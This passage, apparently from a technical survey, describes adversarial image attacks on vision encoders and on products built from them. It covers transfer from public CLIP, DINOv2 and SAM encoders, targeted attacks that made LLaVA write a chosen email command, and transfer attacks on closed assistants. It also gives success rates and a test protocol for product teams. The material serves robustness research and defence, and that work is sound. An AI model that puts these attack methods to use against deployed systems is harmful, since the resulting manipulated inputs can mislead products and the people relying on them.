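The safe distance is the lead divided by the length of the weight difference, and that length is 1.41 for all three products. The first product changes its answer. The condition guarantees that the second product keeps its answer, but not that the third does. The third keeps its answer only because the embedding happened to move at right angles to the weight difference. An attacker who knew the third head would darken both pixels instead, which moves the embedding to (0.5, −0.2), again a distance of 0.57. The third product's lead then falls to −0.3, so its answer changes.

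Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition and tested it on two adversarially trained encoders. They froze each encoder, trained linear heads for new tasks and attacked the resulting models. Every image that met the condition kept its prediction, but so did many that didn't meet it. With the encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 42.2%, though only 13.4% of the images met the condition.

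Nern and colleagues also define an encoder's adversarial sensitivity, which is the largest movement an attack can cause, averaged over a set of images. Measuring it takes no labels and no head, so a team can do it before building anything. The encoder hardened on ImageNet had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet itself, and these results on new tasks:

| New task | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
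|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and streets) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The encoder stayed robust on photographs that resemble ImageNet but lost nearly all of its robustness on tiny pictures enlarged to fit, while clean accuracy hardly varied. A team should therefore measure sensitivity on its own product's images. It can't use the result to rank different encoders, because sensitivity depends on the scale of their embeddings. A low value can also mean that the attack failed to find the largest shift in the embedding.

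The condition can prove that a prediction is safe but not that it is unsafe, so it doesn't establish that products inherit an encoder's weakness. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that inheritance is possible in a simplified mathematical model of images and a network with one hidden layer. In that setting, an encoder can be optimal by the standards of ordinary pretraining and still leave the best head for a new task open to attack. Real encoders are far more complicated, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

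### Attacking products through a public encoder

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 models built on CLIP. The models perform segmentation (outlining objects), object detection, image captioning and question answering about images. The attacker has a public CLIP image encoder, cannot query the target model and does not need to know its task.

Hu and colleagues call their attack Patch Representation Misalignment, or PRM. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and one for the picture as a whole, and updates them all layer by layer. PRM adds up the cosine similarities between the clean and altered versions of every vector in every layer:

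L(δ) = Σ_l Σ_p cos( f_l,p(x), f_l,p(x + δ) )

Here δ is the change to the pixels and f_l,p is the vector for patch p after layer l. The attack lowers this sum in 250 small steps within a budget of 8/255, which turns each vector away from its clean direction. The sum contains no labels or class names, so the same altered picture can be used against any product. The attack also resizes the picture at random as it runs, which helps the change stay effective in products that use other image sizes.

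These are some of the results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

| Model and task | Clean score | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | 54.07 | 6.13 | 11% |
| Detic, detection, classes seen in training | 51.10 | 20.12 | 39% |
| Detic, detection, new classes | 27.81 | 5.17 | 19% |
| LLaVA, captions | 106.9 | 57.0 | 53% |
| LLaVA, question answering | 54.1 | 37.6 | 70% |

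The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The detection score is an average precision. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

Segmentation performance drops most because the task needs a usable vector for every image patch, and PRM damages them all. CAT-Seg, another segmentation model, kept 48% of its score on the COCO-Stuff dataset when Hu and colleagues attacked only the whole-image vectors, but only 9% under the full attack.

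Under attack, detectors lose more of their score on classes they never saw in their own training. The strongest attack left them with an average of 29% of their score on familiar classes and 14% on new ones. A detector learns familiar classes from labelled examples, but for new ones it depends on CLIP's matching of pictures to words, which the attack disrupts.

Question answering held up best, keeping about 67% of its score on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often rely on the wording of the question. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, by Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, gives some support for this. They attacked the image encoder inside PaliGemma, a Google assistant, with changes of about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel value (root mean square). The model kept 12% of its caption score, 54% of its accuracy on open questions and 79% of its accuracy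 on yes/no questions. Guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right.

The share of performance kept therefore overstates how robust LLaVA is at question answering. Suppose it could answer 30% of the questions without the picture (an invented figure). The part of its score that depends on the picture would then have fallen from 24.1 points to 7.6. LLaVA would have kept 32% of that part, compared with 70% of its total score.

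### Mismatched encoders and unrelated surrogates

An attacker may not know which encoder a product uses. Hu and colleagues ran PRM from two CLIP surrogates, the transformer ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. The table gives segmentation scores on the Pascal Context dataset:

| Target and its encoder | Clean | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
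| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| ZegFormer, ViT-B | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 61.97 | 21.63 | 30.79 |

A surrogate with the target's architecture usually does more damage, but a mismatch offers little protection to segmentation models. The mismatched surrogate did slightly more damage to ZegFormer. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot for LLaVA, whose encoder matches neither one. The attack from ConvNeXt-L left LLaVA's question-answering score at 50.2, or 93% of the clean score.

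Both surrogates were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, rather than on OpenAI's data, so their weights differ from those of OpenAI's models even where the architecture is the same. An attacker who has the exact weights used in a product might do better than these results suggest.

Adversarial changes often transfer between unrelated networks, so if images altered to fool CLIP also disrupt a downstream model, that doesn't prove the model inherited the weakness from CLIP. In an early example, *Attack-SAM* (2023) found that images altered to fool an ImageNet classifier also made Segment Anything, Meta's general segmentation model, lose some of its outlines, even though it had learned a different task from different data.

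As a control, Hu and colleagues repeated PRM using a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet, which has the same architecture as the CLIP surrogate but never went through CLIP's training. On COCO-Stuff, CAT-Seg with a ViT-B encoder scored 46.17 on clean images, 24.44 under the attack from the classifier and 4.23 under the attack from CLIP. The classifier's attack therefore caused 52% of the drop that CLIP's attack caused. Across the seven segmentation models compared, that figure ranged from 37% to 60%.

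About half of the damage was thus ordinary fragility. The rest points to shared pretraining but does not quite prove it was the cause, because the CLIP encoder had also learned from far more varied pictures than the classifier. That variety might make it a better surrogate against any target, even one unrelated to CLIP.

### What further training removes

If a product uses a public encoder without changing its weights, an attacker has an exact copy of the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues found that the attacker then needs little knowledge of the rest of the product. They built classification and segmentation heads on a frozen DINOv2 encoder (the small ViT-S) and attacked only the encoder, altering images so that its output vectors pointed in different directions than they did for the clean images. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the segmentation score fell from 81.4 to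 11.6. An attack that used full knowledge of the segmentation head lowered the segmentation score slightly further, to 9.2, but reduced classification accuracy only to 40.6%.

They then fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet and attacked them with pictures prepared on the original public versions. MAE and MSN are encoders that learned from partly hidden pictures. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. The table gives accuracy under attack on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes:

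| Encoder | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning stopped most of these attacks and LoRA stopped hardly any. But two other studies found that attacks survive full fine-tuning.

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that adds the same change to every picture. They train a generator network to push the altered pictures' embeddings away from the clean ones and to alter fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily. They tested the attack on small ResNet18 encoders trained by 14 different methods. With the encoders frozen and a budget of 10/255, its average success rate ranged from 61% to 88%, depending on the training method. With a visible patch covering 3% of the picture, the averages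 were mostly above 90%.

Zhou and colleagues then fully fine-tuned encoders trained with one of these methods, MoCo v2+, on ten classes from each of four datasets. They also tried pruning, deleting between 10% and 70% of a network's weights. They report that the attack still worked well in both tests.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the attacker choose which wrong output the model gives. The attacker picks a "threat image", such as a photograph of a sheep, and trains a generator to alter any other picture so that the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as the threat image. If the two embeddings are identical, every head must give the same output for both pictures. The attacker can therefore steer a classifier without knowing its class names.

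Lei and colleagues measure how often the product assigns altered pictures to the threat image's class, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance. With frozen ResNet18 encoders, the average rate was between 61% and 100%, depending on the datasets. The attack also worked on a CLIP ViT-B/32, at rates from 68% to 100%. After full fine-tuning on STL-10, five of six ResNet18 encoders still led to the threat image's class at least 97% of the time, and the sixth averaged 84%. Lei and colleagues state no numerical perturbation budget, so these rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

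The most likely reason these results conflict is the difference in the amount of fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures. Zhou and colleagues describe using a small amount of data, and Lei and colleagues say that their encoders' weights barely changed. The attacks also differ. Pulfer and colleagues' attack fits each picture to the exact weights of one encoder, and they report that it fails if the picture is resized or flipped. The other two attacks train a generator on many pictures, so the changes it makes may depend less on the exact weights. None of the three studies varies the amount of training alone, so a team can't assume that its own fine-tuning will stop attacks designed for the original encoder.

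Breaking the link between a downstream model and its foundation model also doesn't make the downstream model robust to an attacker who has its new weights. Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned their CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10. Compared with keeping the encoder frozen, this raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the encoder hardened on ImageNet, full fine-tuning instead raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning has no dependable effect on robustness, unlike methods designed to preserve it.

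### Segment Anything and its descendants

Segment Anything, or SAM, outlines whatever object a user marks with a click or a box. It has a large image encoder, a small encoder for the user's marks, and a small decoder that draws the outline. Developers have adapted it to medical scans, aerial photographs and camouflaged animals. They usually fine-tune the image encoder and train the two small parts from scratch.

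Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, assume an attacker who has only the public SAM and knows neither the downstream model's task nor its private training data. In their analysis, fine-tuning can weaken an attack because it changes the gradient. An attacker who follows the public model's gradient therefore deviates from the best direction for attacking the tuned model, sometimes by a lot.

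Xia and colleagues use two methods to help an attack built on the public SAM work on models fine-tuned from it. Before attacking a particular picture, they search for a starting change that disturbs SAM on most pictures and can be adapted to any one of them in a few more steps. They expect a weakness common to most pictures to be more likely to survive fine-tuning. During the attack, they add noise to imitate the unknown changes in the weights, so that the result doesn't depend on the public model's exact gradient. They report that the combined attack misleads various models fine-tuned from SAM, and that adding it to other transfer attacks improves them.

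*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) also uses only SAM's encoder. It searches for a whole region of harmful image changes, defined by its corner points, and samples from that region, assuming that SAM and the models derived from it share such regions. The paper reports that this attack transfers more consistently than earlier ones. For shadow outlining, it also measures how closely the downstream model's features still match those of SAM's encoder, using the distance between the features the two produce for the same altered images.

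Models less closely related to SAM can be harder to fool. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) prepared attacks on the smallest standard SAM and tested them on several variants. HQ-SAM, which keeps much of SAM's architecture, was affected much as SAM was, while the lightweight MobileSAM scored higher under attack. A few hand-picked attack images with perturbations of 8/255 also worked on an online SAM service, but less reliably, possibly because the service preprocesses images.

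### One perturbation against unfamiliar encoders

The attacks described so far start from the product's own encoder or a single related one. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested whether one fixed perturbation could fool any CLIP encoder on any image. They assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP encoders. At each step, the method selects a few encoders from the pool, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least, and adjusts the perturbation to fool them better. The perturbation budget is 12/255, larger than in most tests of CLIP.

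The victims were nine other CLIP encoders, including OpenAI's originals and a SigLIP model. Huang and colleagues measure the share of performance lost, averaged over eight classification datasets:

| Surrogates | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| One encoder | 48.4% |
| Pool of 16 | 69.2% |
| Pool of 32 | 73.6% |
| Pool of 64 | 75.6% |

Replacing OpenAI's CLIP with another lab's version is therefore a weak defence. The attack also works on products whose encoders were not in the pool used to make the perturbation. The perturbation from the largest pool removed 29.6% of LLaVA's caption score on the COCO dataset and 31.5% of its accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures. BLIP2, another open assistant, lost 64.1% and 53.7%. Some combinations of model and dataset were barely affected. For example, MiniGPT-4 lost 4.0% on VizWiz, a different set of questions.

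Even here, some of the damage comes from weaknesses that aren't specific to CLIP. The best ready-made perturbation from ordinary image classifiers removed 50.8% of the accuracy, slightly more than the perturbation from a single CLIP encoder. The comparison is rough because the classifier perturbation came from several networks and a different method. But it means the damage from a single CLIP encoder's universal perturbation is poor evidence that a downstream model inherited CLIP's weakness, unless the tester also tries a perturbation from an unrelated network.

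### A test protocol for a product team

The team needs to know how much damage an attacker can do using the public encoder, and how much of that damage depends on the product sharing the encoder. If most of the damage depends on sharing it, replacing or hardening the encoder should help. If attacks built using an unrelated network do just as much damage, changing the encoder may achieve little.

The test starts with about 1,000 of the product's own pictures, the product's own measure of success and a fixed budget, such as 4/255 with a second run at 8/255. Every picture goes through every condition:

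| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean picture | The starting score |
| Plain grey picture | What the product gets right without seeing anything |
| Random noise at the full budget | Harm from any change of this size |
| Adversarial change made for another picture | Harm from the pattern itself |
| Attack from an unrelated encoder | Ordinary fragility of neural networks |
| Attack from a relative, such as another lab's CLIP | Weakness shared by the family |
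| Attack from the exact public encoder | What an outsider can do with the published weights |
| White-box attack on the finished product | The worst case |

The unrelated encoder should have the same architecture as the product's encoder and similar clean accuracy, but different pretraining data and a different training task. For a product built on CLIP's ViT-B/16, a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet is a reasonable choice. A DINOv2 encoder is a useful second control because it was trained without captions. A small, old classifier would be a poor control, since attacks built on it might fail simply because they are weak.

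The team must first confirm that each attack works on its own surrogate. If an attack barely moves the surrogate's embeddings, its failure against the product doesn't show that the product is robust. All the attacks should use the same number of steps, random resizing and loss. PRM's loss is a good default because it covers every layer. Hu and colleagues found that attacking only the last layer of CAT-Seg left a score of 11.18, compared with 4.23 when they attacked all layers. The team can also use the universal perturbations that Huang and colleagues have released, which only need to be added to the pictures.

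The team should upload all altered pictures through the product's normal path as ordinary 8-bit files, because rounding, compression and resizing can weaken an attack, and real attackers face them too. If the product seems safe only because of this processing, the team should test it again with an attack designed to account for it.

Suppose a product scores 80 on clean pictures, 79 with random noise, 68 under the attack from the unrelated encoder and 30 under the attack from its own public encoder. Ordinary fragility then accounts for a loss of about 12 points, and the shared encoder is the likely cause of the other 38. But the product's encoder may simply be the better surrogate for attacking any model. The team can check this by running both attacks on a second model built on the unrelated encoder. If the weakness is inherited, each model should lose more points under the attack from its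 own encoder. If one attack does more damage to both models, it is merely the stronger attack. Hu and colleagues found the pattern expected from inheritance in SAN, which did worse under the attack from ViT-B/16, and FC-CLIP, which did worse under the one from ConvNeXt-L.

Because every picture goes through every condition, the team can compare attacks picture by picture, which reduces the effect of chance. Let b be the number of pictures that fail only under the attack from the product's own encoder, and c the number that fail only under the unrelated attack. The difference in failure rates is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is about

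1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With 1,000 pictures, b = 180 and c = 40, the difference is 14 points, give or take 2.8.

If an attack from the public encoder does no more damage than one from the unrelated encoder, the team should measure how far the altered pictures move the embeddings in the public encoder and in the product's fine-tuned version. If the embeddings move far in the public encoder but not in the tuned one, fine-tuning has probably broken the transfer. The team can confirm this by attacking the tuned weights directly, and should then keep those weights secret. If the embeddings move far in both and the product's answers still don't change, the head is insensitive to that particular movement. This protection is weaker because it fails once an attacker knows the head, as with the third head in the toy example.

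The result applies only to the version the team tested, so the team should repeat the test whenever the encoder or its training changes. For example, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save money would restore most of the public encoder's weaknesses while leaving the clean scores looking normal.

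## Attacks that carry over to multimodal assistants

A multimodal assistant describes pictures and answers questions about them in free text. Its developer usually connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model by training a small component between them. An attack on the picture must therefore pass through several components to change an answer, and each could in principle weaken the attack.

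### How an assistant is put together

LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. The image encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide and produces a vector for each, so a picture 224 pixels square yields 256 vectors. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, takes the converted vectors and the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenFlamingo uses the same image encoder but a different language model, MPT, and connects the two through extra layers that let the language model use the image vectors as it writes.

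Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe LLaVA's training. In the first stage the connecting layer learns from pictures with captions. In the second, the connecting layer and the language model train together on questions and answers about pictures. Both stages lower the same loss:

−Σ_t log P( y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x, p )

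Here x is the picture, p is the question and y_t is the t-th token of the correct answer. The encoder's weights stay fixed.

An attacker who has the assistant's weights can also use this loss. Changing the pixels to raise it makes the correct answer less likely. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct answer with a chosen sentence and changes the pixels to lower the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with six sentences, using 25 pictures for each. One of the sentences was a command to an email program, which could do real harm if the assistant had access to one. At a budget of 2/255 and with 10,000 steps, the attack made LLaVA write the chosen sentence in all 150 cases. It was much less successful with 500 steps.

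### The encoder matters more than the language model

The altered pixels can affect the language model only through the encoder's vectors. If the damage is mostly done by that point, pictures prepared against one assistant should also work on another that has the same encoder and a different language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo at 4/255. The table gives caption scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs:

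| Pictures | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 115.5 | 79.7 |
| Prepared against LLaVA | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Prepared against OpenFlamingo | 25.5 | 1.1 |

LLaVA kept 22% of its score on adversarial images made against OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo kept 10% of its score on those made against LLaVA. The transferred images caused 80% of the drop that a direct attack caused in LLaVA, and 91% in OpenFlamingo, even though the attack used gradients through the entire assistant it targeted and so could have exploited peculiarities of that assistant's language model.

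Having the exact encoder seems to help the attacker a lot. Hu and colleagues' attack, described in the previous section, used a CLIP encoder with different weights and left LLaVA with 53% of its caption score, despite having twice the budget. But the two attacks differ in other ways too. For example, Hu and colleagues' attack used no captions.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested a case missing from the table, in which the encoder changes and the language model stays the same. When they put a hardened encoder into LLaVA, the transferred images did almost no harm. That fits the explanation, but a hardened encoder resists attacks of every kind. An ordinary encoder with different pretraining would be a cleaner control.

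Malik and colleagues instead trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on attacked pictures, keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder fixed. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, the resulting assistant scored zero on both captions and questions. Its average caption score on clean pictures also fell, from 100.3 to 54.8. Training the later parts of the assistant therefore did not make up for the encoder's vulnerability.

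Malik and colleagues also compared the image vectors after the connecting layer. The vectors of a clean picture and its attacked version had a cosine similarity of about 0.53. Adding random noise to the attacked picture raised the similarity to 0.71, and the answers recovered much of their quality even though the language model was unchanged. They conclude that the attacks work mainly through the image encoder.

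### Steering a model nobody outside can inspect

The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their models' weights, so attackers can't compute gradients through these models. They have to develop attacks using public encoders and rely on those attacks transferring.

The attacks in this line of research all start from two pictures, a source and a target. They alter the source within the budget so that several public encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the target. In outline, they look for the change δ that maximises

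Σ_m w_m · cos( f_m(x_source + δ), f_m(x_target) )

where f_m is the m-th public encoder and w_m is its weight in the sum. The attacker then shows the altered source to the closed model. If the attack works, the model describes the target, for example a kite where a person still sees a clock.

Using several encoders makes the change less specific to any one of them. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the similarity in encoder A and lowers it equally in encoder B, while brightening another pixel raises it slightly in both. An attack on A alone would use both pixels, but an attack on the sum of the similarities would use only the second, because the effects of the first cancel out. The second pixel is also more likely to work on an encoder that wasn't used in the attack.

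*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRA-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders. The attack succeeded on 45% to 77% of picture pairs, depending on which of three closed models it targeted. With only one of the encoders, it succeeded on 6% to 23%.

### From M-Attack to IAU-FOA

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, matches random crops of the source to the target instead of only whole pictures. The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then leading OpenAI models. FOA-Attack (2025) also compares small regions. It groups each picture's patch vectors into clusters and decides which clusters to match using optimal transport, a method for pairing up two sets with the smallest total distance. M-Attack-V2 (2026) averages over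 several crops to steady the gradient.

FRA-Attack, from May 2026, matches the high-frequency part of the patch vectors, which is the fine detail that varies from patch to patch. It leaves out the low-frequency part, which all the patches share, because the whole-picture embedding already covers it. The attack also smooths the gradient before each step, because the fine detail in a gradient tends to be specific to the encoder it came from.

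Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,000 picture pairs at a budget of 16/255. They also ran M-Attack on the same pairs. These are the success rates on the closed models:

| Model | M-Attack | FRA-Attack | FRA-Attack, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 46.9% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 72.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
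| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 67.4% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

M-Attack did much worse here than its paper's title suggests. The newer models may be harder to fool, but the two tests may also differ in method, so improvements in the models alone may not explain the drop.

A reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, and that reasoning can't repair this. However, their test only asked the model to describe the picture, which gave it little to reason about. Reasoning might help more on a task where the model can check the picture against something else, such as an accompanying text.

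In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues introduced IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It uses five public encoders, including DINOv2 and the encoder of a small open assistant. It gives less weight to matches between clusters that have no good counterpart. It also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the attack, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact rendering. In a smaller test, leaving out these variations cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

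The main results again come from 1,000 pairs at 16/255. The tests of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash date from August 2026:

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 24.5% to 32.3% | 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
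| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

M-Attack-V2 scored 38% on GPT-5.4 and 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both papers, although one team used three encoders and the other five. So the two additional encoders seem to add little by themselves, and IAU-FOA's lead comes mostly from how it uses them. It leads FRA-Attack by 67% to 45% on GPT-5.4, but only by 74% to 73% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

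OpenAI's models resisted attacks best in both papers. Whether Claude or Gemini did better depended on the attack. GPT-5.6 was harder to fool than GPT-5.5 with both attacks in the table, while Google's Flash models became slightly easier to fool from 3.5 to 3.7. OpenAI may have changed the encoder, the training or how the service processes images, but outsiders can't tell which.

The IAU-FOA test favours the attacker in one way, because Jia, Qin and colleagues tuned several of the attack's settings on 100 pairs against the first six commercial models. A real attacker would need many queries to do the same. The models from August are a fairer test because they played no part in the tuning. The average success rate, with each developer weighted equally, was 72% on these models and 75% on the first six, so the tuning doesn't explain much of the success.

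### Who decides that an attack succeeded

These success rates depend on a judgement of similarity. Both teams ask the attacked model to describe the altered source and then the target. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 counts as success. In its instructions, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean that the subject is the same but the perspective differs or details are missing.

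Yuan and colleagues also report FRA-Attack's success rates for looser and stricter thresholds:

| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The attack often conveys the main subject but rarely the whole scene. This is much weaker control than Schlarmann and colleagues had over LLaVA, where an attack succeeded only if the model produced the exact target sentence. It may still be enough to get a picture past a filter that looks for a particular subject.

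To check the judge, Yuan and colleagues counted how many of up to three key nouns from the target's description appeared in the description of the altered source. At least one appeared in 73% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them appeared in 20% and 28%, respectively. GPT-4o picks the nouns, so the check still depends on a model's judgement, although they call it judgement-free. A common noun such as "man" can also match by chance.

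Scoring the unaltered source pictures in the same way would be a good control, because it would show how often two unrelated pictures pass as a match. Four older attacks in Yuan and colleagues' test serve as a rough substitute. They succeeded on 0% or 1% of pairs with the closed models, so accidental matches there must be rare. With Gemma 3, an open Google model, the same attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of pairs, and on 4% to 10% even at the 0.9 threshold. Gemma's descriptions of different pictures were probably similar for reasons unrelated to the attacks, so FRA-Attack's 28% on that model is hard to interpret.

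In all these tests, the model describes an image. A product that uses narrower questions may do better or worse, and Yuan and colleagues leave question answering and longer conversations to later work. They also say their method isn't designed for text-heavy screenshots or line drawings, which many business products handle.

### Whether anyone would see the change

The budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. It lets the attacker move a mid-grey pixel of brightness 128 anywhere between 112 and 144. FRA-Attack needs this room. Its average success rate on three closed models, with 100 pairs each, rose steeply with the budget:

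| Budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Schlarmann and colleagues write that an attentive user could notice a change of 4/255. At 16/255, an attentive person would probably see a faint texture, especially in smooth areas such as sky. Jia, Qin and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30.9 decibels for three example pictures, equivalent to a typical change of about 7 brightness levels per colour value. They don't assess image quality over the full set. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared pictures from several attacks side by side in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Two older methods, AnyAttack and AdvDiffVLM, left noticeable artefacts, while the others looked about equally good at 16/255.

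The visibility of an attack matters most when a person looks at the image before the assistant processes it. In a service that processes thousands of uploads automatically, nobody may ever see the image.

Differences in the perturbation budget can also explain results that seem to conflict. AdvDiffVLM succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1% of pairs in Yuan and colleagues' test, which limited perturbations to 16/255, and on 28% in Jia, Qin and colleagues' test, which did not apply that limit.

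### Compression, cropping and blur

Any service may resize or compress a picture before the model gets it. The success rates above already include whatever the commercial services do. Yuan and colleagues added further processing of their own and measured FRA-Attack again on 100 pairs:

| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
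| Cropping the edges, then enlarging | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

Compression didn't weaken the attack, and cropping with resizing if anything made it stronger. The blur removed most of the effect, even though it was weak, with about 62% of each pixel's new value coming from the original pixel and the rest from its neighbours.

Filtering weakens IAU-FOA less, but the set of filters was different. Its average success rate on six commercial models was 85.5% without a filter, 80.3% after the same JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The most effective of the six defences, a learned method called DISCO, reduced the rate to 58.7%. These figures come from 100 pairs, on which the attack's success rate was about ten points higher than on the full 1,000.

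These results don't show whether blurring is a good defence, because the attacks weren't designed to survive it. An attacker who expects blurring can include it when optimising the attack.

### The models in use now

Developers replace their models faster than researchers can test them. The IAU-FOA paper covers successors to all the closed models in the FRA-Attack paper, but developers have since replaced those too. Neither paper covers the newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4.

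Results so far give little reason to expect a new version to solve the problem. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 45% on GPT-5.5 to an average of 29% on the three versions of GPT-5.6, but IAU-FOA still fooled each of them more than half the time. A team building on a current model should assume that such attacks work until it has tested the model itself. Teams still using an older version can use the published rates directly, at least for picture descriptions.

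### Shared encoder or similar features

FRA-Attack prepares its pictures on CLIP encoders only, yet it also works on open assistants with other encoders. Yuan and colleagues tested six open assistants, whose encoders belong to the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families. The success rate was between 57% and 87% on five of them, with Gemma the exception. Encoders with separate weights can evidently learn features similar enough for the same change to a picture to work on more than one of them, as Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations also suggested. Successful attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini therefore don't show that these assistants contain CLIP.

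The single-encoder test gives some evidence that the closed models don't use an unchanged copy of CLIP's ViT-B/16. A model that did should nearly always describe an attacked picture as the target when this encoder represents the two almost identically. Attacks on that encoder alone succeeded on 6% of pairs with GPT-5.4, 14% with Gemini and 23% with Claude. Resizing by the service might explain some of the failures, and the test doesn't show whether the models use other public encoders or fine-tuned versions of this one.

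If attacks transfer because most encoders learn similar features, keeping the encoder secret gives only partial protection. A team that tests a closed model with attacks built on one public encoder could measure a 6% success rate when attacks built on three would have reached 45%, so the test should use several encoders with different pretraining.

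## Text, speech, time-series and tabular foundation models

Limiting how much each pixel can change makes sense for images because every pixel uses the same scale and people barely notice a change of a few brightness levels. Sound is much the same, but sensor readings, table columns and words are not, so researchers have had to define a "small change" separately for each. The margin bound for a frozen encoder with a linear head holds for any type of input, but applying it requires first deciding how much the attacker may alter.

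### Speech

A recording is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can shift all of them slightly, as with pixels. The budget is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

10 × log₁₀( power of the speech / power of the perturbation )

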